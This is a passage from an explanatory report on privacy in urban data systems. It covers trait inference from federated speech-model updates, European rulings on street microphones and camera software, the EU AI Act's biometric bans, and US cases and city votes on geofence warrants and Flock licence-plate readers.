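| Speech disorder or none | 59% | 76% | 81% |
| Calm or angry | 52% | 67% | 83% |
| Male or female | 64% | 63% | 46% |

Gender was the hardest trait to detect here, although it is the easiest to hear in a voice. Al-Ali and colleagues suggest that a model changes most when it is trained on speech unlike its earlier training data. The models' original training data included many men and women, but Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT were trained on audiobooks read by native English speakers.

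To test this, the team first trained Wav2Vec2 on 137 extra recordings covering ten accents. The attack had previously recognised each of these accents at least 90% of the time, but after the training it recognised none of them more than 20% of the time. Five other accents, including Polish and Japanese, remained easy to recognise when the model had not been trained on them. Federated learning may therefore give the least protection to residents whose speech is least like the model's training data, and they are often the people for whom speech recognition already works worst. A varied collection of speech from volunteers would improve both privacy and accuracy, which is a good reason to build and share one.

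The scores probably overstate the danger in everyday use. The test of speech disorders had only 15 speakers, and the test of emotions had only 24 actors. In the tests of age and accent, everyone read the same sentence, so the recordings differed in little except the voice. Each update also came from a single recording, whereas an update from a phone that trained on a month of speech would combine many.

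The attack depends on seeing one person's update at a time, so a server that could see only the sum of thousands of updates, as in CityOS's encrypted reports, could not carry it out in this form. Adding noise would also limit what any one person contributes to the finished model. Google does this for the models that suggest the next word on its Gboard keyboard. *Ted is writing things* gives their ε as 0.69 to 10.61, depending on the language. A higher ε means a weaker privacy guarantee, so people who type in some languages have a far weaker guarantee than others.

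## When may a European city record or analyse its streets?

A European city that plans to publish only totals with random noise added still has to collect data first. If its cameras or microphones handle personal data, even briefly, the GDPR applies and the city needs a legal basis. Antwerp, Orléans and Nice each argued that they were only looking for loud sounds or badly parked cars. All three lost, but for different reasons, and the Belgian decision leaves cities much more freedom than the French ones.

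### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR lists six legal bases for using personal data, and a city needs at least one. Consent is the best known. Contracts, legal obligations and threats to someone's life rarely fit a street sensor. Companies often rely on their "legitimate interests", but public authorities can't do so when carrying out their official tasks. That usually leaves the public interest basis, which lets a city use personal data if this is necessary for a task the law has given it. (Police work on crimes mostly comes under a separate EU directive.)

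Recording or analysing a street is necessary only if no realistic, less intrusive method would achieve the same aim. The intrusion must also be proportionate to the benefit. Flanders' data protection regulator has applied this to towns that want to enforce speed limits with number-plate cameras, advising that they should first prove objectively that drivers speed on the road in question, according to The Brussels Times' *Flemish Data protection group call for transparent use of number plate recognition*.

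The GDPR gives stronger protection to sensitive data, such as information about someone's health, politics, religion or sexual orientation. It forbids the use of this data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. A city that relies on the exception for substantial public interest needs a law with specific safeguards for the people concerned, and a general power to keep order is not enough.

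The city must also tell people what data it collects, why, on what legal basis, who receives the data and how long it keeps them. If the legal basis is public interest, people can object for reasons related to their own situation, and the city must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

The city must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting anything likely to put people at high risk, such as large-scale monitoring of a public area. In it, the city describes what it will do with the data, judges whether that is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to people, and sets out measures to reduce them.

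### Why passers-by can't easily consent or object

Belgium's data protection regulator, the Autorité de protection des données, ruled out consent as a legal basis for using microphones in Antwerp's streets to measure noise (*Décision quant au fond 29/2025*, 2025). Consent must be freely given, but a city has power over the people who walk through it. Anyone who refused would also have had to avoid a large and busy part of town.

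Objecting is just as difficult. To leave one person's voice out of the recordings, the software would first have to recognise it, which requires a voiceprint, so the objector would have to give the city more data than everyone else. The regulator's inspectors concluded that Antwerp could not rely on public interest because it had no practical way to honour objections. In their view, only a law that validly restricted the right to object could have solved this.

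Processing data on the device avoids part of the problem because it leaves little for anyone to object to. Some cameras in Antwerp already do this. They hold images for milliseconds, blur them on the camera and turn them into counts, which a server keeps for three months, according to a notice from the city government, Stad Antwerpen. The notice still offers people access to their data, although the city probably has nothing to show someone whose image it has already destroyed.

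### Thirty microphones in the student quarter

Antwerp's noise project kept far more. In 2022 the city put 30 sound sensors in its student quarter, most of them no higher than the first floor. It wanted to find out what was causing the noise and whether "nudges", gentle prompts to behave differently, would reduce it. The system worked in five steps:

1. Each sensor recorded all day and night and cut the sound into 10-second files. It stored these for eight hours in encrypted form, with the time and the sensor's location.
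2. It measured the loudness of each file and sent the figure to Google's cloud.
3. Loud sound between 7 pm and 7 am triggered further analysis. So did a report from a resident through an app, which made the system fetch the recording from that place and time.
4. The sensor then sent the 10-second file to the contractor, whose staff listened to it and labelled it as, for example, breaking glass, a moped, singing or chatting.
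5. The contractor combined each label with a mel spectrogram, a picture of how the energy in a sound is spread across pitches over time, and used the pairs to train an AI model to recognise noises.

The model could then choose a nudge in real time. The pilot ran for 40 weeks, with nudges in only eight. Noise reports fell, but the people running the tests could not tell whether the nudges had worked or residents had grown tired of reporting. The long-term plan was for each sensor to classify sounds itself within a second and send only the category.

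In June 2022 a resident of a nearby street, who often walked or cycled through the area, complained to the regulator. Antwerp replied that the complainant had no proof of having been recorded. The regulator's Litigation Chamber, which decides cases after the inspectors have investigated, accepted the complaint because the sensors covered everyone who passed. If such proof were required, hardly anyone could challenge a street microphone, since passers-by cannot find out what it has picked up.

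### Antwerp's defence

Antwerp and its contractor argued that they had not processed any personal data. The city said it was speculative that the sensors would pick up speech, and both said that nobody could link a recording to an identifiable person. The city added that recordings stayed encrypted on the sensor unless something triggered their release. It also argued that a spectrogram could identify a speaker only by comparison with a known voice, and that the project had never collected known voices.

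Three facts counted against it. Four of the model's categories were kinds of human voice, and the city insisted that the purpose was to tackle noise made by people. In May 2022 the responsible member of the city's executive had also told the complainant that the raw data could, in exceptional cases, allow people to be identified indirectly.

Antwerp also had access to the local police, the national population register and cameras in the same streets. One resident's report gave a street and house number and blamed Dutch students in an Airbnb. Someone who matched that report with the recording from the same place and time could probably have found out who was talking.

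The chamber took a stricter view of the spectrograms than its inspectors, who thought that the city could not reasonably identify anyone from them, although Google might. The chamber reasoned that if the city could identify people from the recordings, it could also identify them from spectrograms it had made from those recordings. Software can also turn a spectrogram back into sound, with a loss of quality that nobody had measured. Chae and Son later recovered words from a detailed sound spectrum, which makes that worry more plausible, though their recordings were much cleaner than street sound.

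The case against Google is weaker. Google uses voiceprints in its own services, but the decision gives no evidence that the company looked at Antwerp's spectrograms or tried to match them to anyone.

Antwerp defended the project's purpose more successfully. The inspectors considered the public interest in reducing street noise relatively limited and suggested using loudness alone to trigger the nudges. The chamber replied that residents' sleep was a pressing social need, that loudness could not distinguish a party from a lorry, and that nobody can prove a pilot's results in advance.

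### What the Litigation Chamber upheld

The inspectors made 18 findings. The chamber agreed with most of them, but not with their view that the city could never have run such a project without consent.

| Inspectors' findings | Litigation Chamber |
|---|---|
| 1. The city was the controller | Upheld; nobody disputed it |
| 2. Recording conversations without consent met the material conditions of Belgium's eavesdropping offence | Not among the charges it considered |
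| 3, 4 and 6. Public interest could not justify the recordings or spectrograms, and the recordings needed consent | Rejected in part: public interest could have been enough if speech had been unintelligible. As run, the project broke the ban on using sensitive data |
| 5. Spectrograms of voices were personal and biometric data | Upheld |
| 7 and 14. The city had no workable way to handle objections and had not looked for one | No ruling |
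| 8. Notices were incomplete and misleading | Upheld |
| 9 and 13. The city did too little to make speech unrecognisable or avoid biometric data | Upheld |
| 10. It used 10-second clips where 2 seconds would do | Upheld |
| 11. It recorded around the clock | Upheld |
| 12. It trained and tested the system in public without consent | Not pursued: nobody had proved that public recordings were unnecessary |
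| 15. It did not properly check the contractor | Upheld |
| 16 and 17. It had to do an impact assessment, and the one it did was inadequate | Upheld |
| 18. It did not assess transfers outside Europe, and spectrograms sat unencrypted in Google's cloud | Upheld |

The chamber left the right to object undecided because it could not establish from the written arguments that the complainant had used it. The complainant had told the city they wanted to walk and talk in the street without being recorded, but the chamber treated this only as a possible objection. Other cities therefore still don't know what a workable objection to a street microphone would look like.

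Several of the technical failings would have been easy to avoid. Antwerp said 10 seconds was the shortest clip that could train the model, but the contractor had said in its offer that two seconds was enough. The city's rules on night noise apply from 10 pm, yet the sensors recorded all day and the analysis began at 7 pm. The contractor had proposed stopping its staff from playing consecutive clips in order, so that they couldn't follow a conversation, but this restriction was never introduced.

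Antwerp's privacy notice left out the legal basis, three subcontractors, the transfer of data outside Europe and several rights, including the right to object. It said only that the city would keep the data for the duration of the project. According to the inspectors, the city thought it could infer people's consent from the signs in the street. The city offered no defence on transparency or transfers.

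The impact assessment came too late to change much. The city's data protection officer raised problems in November 2021, received no answer, and then found that the city had already published the contract specifications. The contractor began the assessment only after winning the contract, and the officer approved it 20 days after the award. At that time the contractor had one full-time worker, its chief executive, who was also listed as its data protection officer and security adviser. Antwerp told the hearing that procurement rules left it unable to act when the contractor's assurances proved wrong. That is a good reason to do the assessment before the tender, when a city can still make the contract require two-second clips and unintelligible speech.

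The Autorité de protection des données reprimanded Antwerp in February 2025, more than two years after the pilot ended, but did not fine it. It gave the city 30 days to delete every recording and spectrogram that contained voices and to inform everyone who had received them. The order does not cover the AI model the contractor had trained on the recordings.

### How unintelligible speech has to be

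The chamber was willing to accept a less intrusive version of the project. Over 40 weeks in a busy area, some passers-by were bound to discuss their health, politics or sexual orientation, so the intelligible recordings included sensitive data. Under EU case law, the ban on processing sensitive data covers an entire dataset if it contains even one sensitive item that can't be separated from the rest. The municipal law that gives Antwerp a general duty to keep public order lacked the safeguards needed for an exception.

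The chamber said that recordings too short and poor in quality to make out conversations would have contained no sensitive data, and that the same municipal law would then have been a sufficient basis. The inspectors had found in their technical analysis that a model could still recognise types of noise in such recordings. The chamber stressed that this was a temporary pilot in a limited area, with a plan to move processing onto the sensors, so a permanent citywide network would need a new analysis.

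The decision sets no test for when speech counts as unintelligible, which is hard to establish. Rajasekhar and colleagues found that an ordinary recogniser failed on lightly smoothed speech, but one trained on such speech could recognise it. A city should therefore test its protection against software trained to recognise the protected speech.

Removing the words would not make the data anonymous either, because Chae and Son found that measurements that hide the words can still reveal who is speaking. A city that followed the chamber's advice might have a legal basis, but it would probably still need proper notices, an impact assessment and a way to respond to people who object.

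### Microphones that steer cameras

In October 2021 Orléans signed a contract with the company Sensivic to test detectors for "abnormal" sounds, such as gunshots, screams or breaking glass. The city stored almost nothing. Each detector cut sound into samples of about 10 milliseconds and compared them with sounds in its memory. If it found a match, the nearest security camera turned towards the noise and an operator received an alert.

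The city argued that the detectors sensed only vibrations, not sound, and involved no personal data. It also relied on the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, under which nobody may prevent what the law does not forbid.

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL (2023), inspected the system after a complaint from La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group. It found that the system kept data for at most 64 milliseconds, the time needed to anonymise a sample, and that neither the city nor Sensivic received any recordings. However, someone could re-identify a person by pairing the sound with video, so the combined system did process personal data. It was also illegal, because French law at the time of the inspections let municipalities install security cameras only without sound. The regulator formally reminded the city and Sensivic of their legal obligations.

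The city disconnected the detectors from its cameras in October 2022, but Sensivic kept them running to improve its product. The CNIL considered that this use involved no personal data, given how the detectors were configured when it inspected them. That is compatible with the Antwerp decision, because Sensivic's detectors destroyed each sample within 64 milliseconds, while Antwerp's sensors kept eight hours of conversations that could be played back. The CNIL did not declare the detectors lawful under every other rule, and it wanted a specific law for such devices because of the risks to people's freedoms.

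La Quadrature also asked a court to annul the contract, and the Tribunal administratif d'Orléans (2024) did so on 12 July. The judges noted that an operator who received an alert could identify whoever had made the noise or was standing nearby. The city said the detectors did not have to be linked to cameras, but the contract provided for that link, and the deputy mayor for security had publicly presented it as the purpose of the pilot.

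The judges then held that the system met none of the conditions for lawful processing. They found that even if it was useful for the mayor's policing powers, it was not necessary for them. They addressed this in one sentence and did not discuss alternatives, so the judgment gives cities little guidance on what would count as necessary. They did not order deletion because there was no data to delete.

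La Quadrature du Net's *First victory in court against AI-powered audio surveillance* argues that audio detectors are illegal even without cameras. The group reasons that an alert is useful only if someone goes to find out who caused it, so the purpose is always to identify people. The court did not decide this point, and the argument seems too broad because it would also cover a burglar alarm that sends a guard to look.

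La Quadrature points out that the CNIL strongly criticised and stopped a similar system in Saint-Étienne in 2019. Orléans still signed its contract two years later.

### Parked cars outside schools in Nice

Nice wanted to use software to analyse video from its existing street cameras and alert the municipal police when a car was parked illegally outside a school during opening hours. In May 2025 the CNIL advised that French law did not allow this, and the city went to court to have that opinion annulled.

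On 30 January 2026 the Conseil d'État (2026), France's highest administrative court, ruled against Nice. The law on public security cameras permits them for several purposes, including recording traffic offences, but does not mention software that analyses the images systematically and automatically. The court held that this omission did not amount to permission, and that no other law permitted such software. Nice also argued that its system was not "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, but the court found that this made no difference.

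It is reasonable to want parliament to decide which tasks camera software may perform before cities start adding them. Software can watch every camera all day, which an officer can't, and a city can give its cameras new tasks with an update. The drawback is that a modest safety measure, such as flagging badly parked cars outside a school, has to wait for legislation. This can seem odd, because a police officer may already watch the same screen for those cars, and software that flags only cars could well be less intrusive than a person who sees everyone at the school gate.

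In Belgium, by contrast, the Litigation Chamber accepted a general municipal law as a possible basis for AI analysis of street sound, if no sensitive data was involved. Both countries apply the GDPR, but each defines a city's public tasks in its own law. A city therefore can't assume that a system is legal just because another country's regulator would accept it.

### When software recognises voices or faces

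None of these systems was designed to recognise people automatically, and the AI Act has separate rules for systems that are. It bans the police, and anyone acting on their behalf, from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible places. The term means comparing people at a distance, as they pass, with a database of known individuals.

The ban is usually illustrated with live facial recognition, but it should also apply to a microphone that checks passers-by against suspects' voiceprints. The definition of biometric data on artificialintelligenceact.eu covers physical, physiological and behavioural characteristics, which is wide enough to include voices.

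The Act has three exceptions, summarised in the recital published by Springlex. Each applies only where the use is strictly necessary:

- searching for victims of certain crimes, or for missing people;
- responding to certain threats to people's lives or physical safety, or of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying suspects in serious crimes on a fixed list, which includes rape, armed robbery and sabotage.

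*Article 5 Prohibited AI practices* limits the last exception to offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Night noise in Belgium carries at most five days in prison, so it would not qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that each country can choose whether to adopt the exceptions. Police can't use them where national law has not adopted them.

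The ban covers only identification for law enforcement. Identification for other purposes, such as admitting people to a building, remains subject to the GDPR's restrictions on biometric data. The ban also does not cover police searches of stored recordings, which the Act treats as a high-risk use.

The text published by Prighter also bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. That list includes none of the eight traits on which Wang, Lin and colleagues tested audio models, although accent could stand in for race. A system that guessed the incomes of passers-by from their voices would therefore fall outside this ban, but it would still need a legal basis under the GDPR. The ban also exempts some police uses and the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets.

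Some of these rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new date.

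| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on live identification by police and on inferring the listed traits from biometric data | 2 February 2025 |
| New bans on AI systems for sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as law enforcement | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |

Until December 2027, a resident who wants to challenge a police search of stored street recordings will have to rely mainly on data protection law and national rules.

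According to the recitals of the amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), organisations using AI may now process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. Previously, the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. A city could now have a legal route to check whether its speech software makes more mistakes with callers from some ethnic groups, which is hard to do without knowing which groups they belong to.

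## How do US courts and city councils limit access to residents' data?

An American city can usually put up a camera without first finding a legal basis, because the United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. The main national limit is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Police normally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A judge may issue one only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence. The warrant must describe what the police may search.

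Disputes over residents' data are often about whether looking at it counts as a search. If it doesn't, police don't need a warrant, and any limits have to come from legislatures or city councils.

### Records held by companies

For decades, US courts usually let police see information that people had given to companies. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no constitutional protection for his cheques and deposit slips, because he had given the information to the bank. In 1979 it ruled the same way on the phone numbers a person dials. Under this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, anyone who gives information to a company takes the risk that the company will pass it to the police.

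The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of shop robberies had ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used. The Court held that this was a search because such records reveal far more than a deposit slip and are hard to avoid creating, since it is hard to live without a phone. The Court did not decide whether police needed a warrant for less than a week of records.

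### Nineteen phones near a credit union

The next case began on 20 May 2019, when a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Security cameras showed him apparently talking on a phone, but police could not identify him. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find the phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. This one ordered Google to find phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union. Google's Location History feature recorded where users' phones were about every two minutes.

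The search had three steps:

1. Google gave police the locations, without names, of all the phones it had recorded inside the circle between 4:20 and 5:20 pm. There were 19.
2. Police chose nine of these, and Google supplied two hours of movements for each, including movements outside the circle.
3. Police chose three of the nine, and Google supplied the users' names and contact details.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and left for a residential area right after it. Prosecutors charged him, and he asked the courts to exclude the Google data. The appeals court split seven to seven on whether there had been a search. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three that there had been.

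### Why two hours of data were enough

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, found Google's records more intrusive than those in *Carpenter*, though Google's covered a much shorter time.

| | *Carpenter* | *Chatrie* |
|---|---|---|
| Whose records police requested | One known suspect's | Everyone's near the credit union |
| Period | Seven days | Two hours |
| Precision | An area of one-eighth to four square miles | About 20 metres |
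| Average records per day | 101 | 720 |

Google could estimate which floor of a building a phone was on. Police could look back at anybody's movements without having suspected them at the time. Users also consulted the records, much as they would a diary.

The government argued that two hours was too short to reveal much about anyone. Kagan replied that one visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer can be private, and that police could use the same method to see who attended a political rally. She also rejected the idea that a short enough period would not count as a search. A short wiretap is still a search, and the Court's leading case on the subject involved only 18 minutes of recordings. Police who can choose any two hours from a complete record will choose the most useful ones, so a time limit does little to restrain them. A limit would also be hard to apply. If six hours were exempt,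 courts would have to decide whether an officer could ask for six hours, wait a little and ask for six more.

The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to switch Location History on, which only about a third of Google's account holders had done. The majority answered that Google prompted people repeatedly and warned Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" without it. The prompt did not tell them how often or how precisely Google would record their location. Nearly everything on a smartphone requires the user to switch something on, so the government's reasoning could also have left emails and photographs unprotected.

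### Where the other justices disagreed

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with Kagan but would also have ruled that at least the second and third steps were unlawful. The warrant let officers decide whose data to examine more closely without going back to a judge. Officers first asked for further data on all 19 phones and shortened the list only because Google insisted. Even the data for the shorter list showed people travelling to homes, a school and a hospital.

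Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result by treating the data as the user's property. In its terms, Google called the data the user's information, and users could edit or delete it. He compared Google to a valet, who may park a customer's car but doesn't own it. He would have dropped the test of "reasonable" expectations of privacy because he thinks judges have no reliable way to decide which expectations are reasonable.

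In the main dissent, Justice Samuel Alito described the data as two hours of movements around a public place, which Chatrie had voluntarily shared with Google. He thought the third-party doctrine settled the matter. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part of Alito's opinion arguing that the Court should not have decided the case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett did not object to hearing the case or to *Carpenter*, but she agreed with Alito that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy.

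Alito's best point is that the Court treats similar records inconsistently. Card payments can show which clinics, churches and bars someone visits, and it is hard to manage without a card, yet the Fourth Amendment still doesn't require police to get a warrant for bank records. Gorsuch, who wants more protection, also asked why bank and location records should be treated differently. The majority said that location records are more revealing and not "truly shared", but this describes a difference in degree without showing at what point police need a warrant.

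A transit app that logs a phone's location collects data much like the Location History records in *Chatrie*. A plastic transit card can record many of the same journeys, but it isn't a phone, and often a public agency rather than a company already holds the records. *Chatrie* does not settle whether police need a warrant for the card records.

### What the Court left undecided

The Court sent the question of the warrant's validity back to the appeals court, which must decide whether each step had probable cause and a precise enough description. The ruling does not rule out searches without a warrant in emergencies.

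Chatrie may not benefit from the ruling. Courts often admit evidence if police relied in good faith on a warrant that later proves defective. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), this good-faith exception will almost certainly apply to him.

The method used in his case is also obsolete, because Google began storing Location History on users' own phones in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer these warrants. That change probably protects Google's users more reliably than the ruling does, because there is no central record to request. But many other apps still store locations centrally. NC Criminal Law cites Starbucks, whose app collects precise locations and whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep them. Police would now normally need a warrant to demand that data.

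### Location data that agencies buy

US immigration and customs agencies have also obtained phone location data without a warrant by buying it from data brokers. The data usually doesn't include names, but knowing a few places and times where someone was is enough to pick out most people's traces.

*Chatrie* was about data that police demanded, and its wording gives some support to both sides of the argument about purchases. Kagan writes in one passage that police intrude on privacy when they "demand the information", and in another when they "acquire" it. If acquiring the data is the intrusion, paying for it should make no difference, since police learn the same things either way. The agencies can answer that a broker sells willingly, often to anyone who pays, and that the Fourth Amendment restricts the government rather than companies. Gorsuch's approach might protect people less when police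 buy data, because an app's terms may give the user far fewer rights over the data than Google's did.

According to *Flock off*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, think the ruling could meaningfully affect such purchases. Both groups campaign against this kind of surveillance, and the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

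Legislatures could decide sooner than the courts whether government agencies need a court order to buy residents' data. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require one for many of these purchases, but the Senate did not pass it. Montana restricted purchases by its own agencies in 2025.

### Licence-plate cameras on public roads

A licence-plate reader photographs passing vehicles, and software reads their plates. The largest American supplier, Flock Safety, has cameras in more than 5,000 cities and towns, according to an advocacy group's count cited in Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground*. The system stores each picture with the time, the place and details such as the car's make and model. Officers can search for one plate, or for every vehicle that passed a place at a given time.

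Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* points out that *Chatrie* never mentions plate readers. The majority's reasoning can still help either side in a dispute over them. In *Knotts* (1983), police followed a car using a radio beeper, and the Court held that a driver on a public road has no reasonable expectation of privacy because anyone can see the car. Kagan distinguished that case partly because phones go into homes and doctors' offices, which roadside cameras can't do. But she also relied on later decisions, which accept that people don't expect police to log their car's every movement, even on public roads.

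Trial judges have since disagreed about whether searching Flock's database is a search under the Fourth Amendment. In September 2026 Judge Virginia Phillips, in California, held that it is not, as Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) reports. In October Judge Sara Hill, in Oklahoma, held that it is. The R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) calls hers the first such ruling in the country against a Flock search.

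The Oklahoma case began when a plate reader on a sheriff's deputy's car in Tulsa County detected a California plate. The deputy followed the car and looked it up in Flock, which returned a month of records with more than 50 sightings in several states. Hill excluded the evidence that police later found in the car. She wrote that a friend might mention seeing you drive past a shop, but you would not expect a stranger to produce a log of your car's movements for the past 30 days.

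In November an Alabama judge, Bill Lewis, declined to follow Hill. The defendant, accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex, wanted the court to exclude evidence from a license plate search. Lewis relied on the rule about public roads and described the database as a set of snapshots, since it records drivers only when they pass a camera. Hill had warned about how such networks could grow, but Lewis held that a court "may not speculate about what the future may hold" (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*).

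Lewis is right that plate records show far fewer sightings than phone records. Fifty in a month is fewer than two a day, compared with Google's 720. But the number of sightings may be the wrong measure. The Supreme Court said in *Chatrie* that whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds, and an officer who types in a plate can't know whether two sightings will come back or 200. On that reasoning, judges should ask what the whole network can reveal, in which case the answer could change as cities add cameras.

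Trial rulings like these do not bind other courts, so police in different places may face different rules until appeals courts decide. Writing two weeks before news of the Alabama decision, Tokson (2026) argues in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* that recent federal and state cases suggest the cameras are unconstitutional. A Flock spokesman says most courts have sided with the company.

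### How one city's records reach other agencies

A city that installs license plate readers to find stolen cars may also be giving police in other states access to its data. Flock's network links thousands of separate plate reader systems, and when an agency shares its records, officers elsewhere can search them alongside their own. Through this network, a deputy in Tulsa could see where a car had been in other states.

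In May 2025, a Texas sheriff's office searched 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who officers said had given herself an abortion. Sanders, citing the news site 404 Media, writes that the search included cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal. The sheriff said her family feared she was bleeding to death and the office only wanted to get her to a hospital. Even if that was the only reason, the communities that paid for those cameras had no say in the search.

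Flock asks officers to enter a reason or case number for each search, and others have found abuses by auditing the resulting logs. Techdirt reports that the EFF analysed logs from June 2024 to October 2025 and found that more than 80 agencies had used language that perpetuates harmful stereotypes about Romani people.

A log records only what the officer typed. The Tulsa deputy entered "traffic violation" and "investigation", although Hill found that the deputy knew only that the car had a Californian plate at the time. A city that bans searches for a certain purpose therefore depends on officers elsewhere to state their purpose honestly.

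Local rules about who may log in can fail too. Cushing reports in *license plate readers*, a collection of Techdirt posts, that police have run searches for federal agencies that were not allowed direct access to Flock's database. The city's settings would not have blocked such a search, because the person logging in was a local officer. To prevent this, a city would have to share with fewer agencies or keep its records for less time.

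### The police case for the cameras

A license plate is often the best lead from a witness or security camera, and police can't post an officer at every junction. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) lists missing people, stolen cars and violent crimes among the cases where plate readers help. Tokson, who criticizes warrantless searches, acknowledges studies suggesting that the readers can reduce car theft and examples of other crimes they have helped solve.

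The studies are better evidence than the examples, because a list of solved cases leaves out how many police would have solved anyway and how many searches led nowhere. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar areas or periods with and without cameras, and count solved cases as well as reported crimes. Evidence on geofence warrants is similarly limited. Google received 982 of them in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, yet the U.S. Supreme Court noted uncertainty about how often they worked.

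Some uses of license plate cameras require keeping more records than others. To find a stolen car, a camera can compare each plate with a list of wanted vehicles and delete those that don't match. New Hampshire requires police to delete them within three minutes. Reconstructing where a suspect drove last week requires a record of everyone's journeys, because nobody knew then who the suspect would be. A city could reasonably allow the first use and either ban the second or require a warrant for it.

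### Making councils vote first

Some cities have surveillance ordinances, which let the elected council decide whether police may use a new surveillance tool before they start using it. Police must typically publish rules for the tool's use and a report on what it does, what it costs and how it might affect residents' rights. The council then holds a public hearing and votes. If it approves the tool, police must report each year on how they have used it.

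San Diego shows the value and limits of this process. About a decade ago, the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlight cameras and sensors to collect data on traffic and other city conditions. Residents later learned that police were using the video, and public opposition ended the programme. The council adopted a surveillance ordinance in 2022. The following year, the city's new privacy board advised against a police plan for streetlight cameras with plate readers, but the council approved it.

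On 16 November 2026 the San Diego City Council reversed course and voted 7–0 to end the Flock contract. The date and vote count come from a San Diego Union-Tribune report republished by PANA, a local campaign group, in *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). Hindmon and Rusch (2026) confirm the decision in the public broadcaster KPBS's programme *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*. The decision covers about 500 streetlight cameras, according to KOGO News' *City Votes To Turn Off 500 Flock Cameras* (2026).

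Bowen (2026) noted in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR*, after an earlier committee vote, that the mayor could veto the decision. Ludy (2026) reports in *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras* that by 7 December the city had begun the process of removing the cameras, which are due to be gone by 1 February.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the ordinance. Several councillors changed their minds around the time it emerged that an officer might have used the cameras to track a victim of domestic violence, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). The ordinance had given them public reports and an established process for reviewing the technology, but it had not stopped them from initially approving it.

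Cities can also reject cameras without a surveillance ordinance. Tokson counts more than 80 cities that have cancelled contracts for plate readers or declined to renew them. Only around two dozen places had surveillance ordinances by the early 2020s, so many of these cities probably acted without one. But votes don't show how many tools police never proposed because they expected a public fight. A fair test of the ordinances would compare what police buy in similar cities with and without one.

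Eighty cities is also few compared with the 5,000 or more places where Flock operates. A San Diego driver who crosses into a neighbouring city may still pass Flock cameras, and Cushing notes that private citizens own many of the cameras in the network. A council that stops its own city from adding to the network therefore can't remove its residents from records collected by other cities and private camera owners.

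### Recording what people say

American law has long protected conversations more strictly than people's movements. The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept a phone call or secretly record a private conversation unless at least one of the people talking consents. Police need a special court order to listen without anyone's consent. They can get one only to investigate certain crimes, and they must explain why ordinary methods would not work.

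Federal law generally lets a city record 311 calls because the city is a party to them and can consent to the recording. About a dozen states, including California, generally require everyone on a confidential call to consent. Call centres there usually announce that they are recording and treat callers who stay on the line as having agreed. The law is less clear when a city uses an AI contractor. A contractor that only records for the city resembles a tape recorder, but people suing companies in California have argued that a contractor able to use calls for its own purposes is an outsider listening in.

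A street microphone is harder to justify, because neither of two people talking as they walk past has consented to being recorded. The Act protects their conversation if they could reasonably expect that nobody was intercepting it. That probably excludes an argument shouted across a road, but it could well include a quiet conversation on an empty pavement. The city can't know in advance which kind the microphone will pick up, so it would be safer to destroy speech on the device before anyone can hear it.

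The Wiretap Act protects what people say, but it doesn't specifically protect the sound of their voice, as Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 does. Under the Illinois law, before a company collects a person's voiceprint, it must tell them in writing why it is collecting the voiceprint and how long it will keep it, and get their written consent. The company may not sell the voiceprint. An ordinary recording is not automatically a voiceprint, so cases can depend on whether software measured the features that distinguish one speaker from another.

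People can sue under the Illinois law without proving that they lost money. A company owes $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one. Since 2024, repeatedly collecting the same person's voiceprint in the same way has counted as a single violation. Texas also restricts the collection of voiceprints, but only its attorney general can enforce the law.

The Illinois law does not apply to state and local government, or to contractors while they are working for it. A Chicago resident could therefore sue a retailer that made a voiceprint without permission, but not the city's 311 service. If the city's contractor used 311 calls to build a voice-recognition product for other customers, the resident could argue that the contractor was no longer working for the city and so was not exempt.

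## What do companies gain from urban data, and what terms do cities set?

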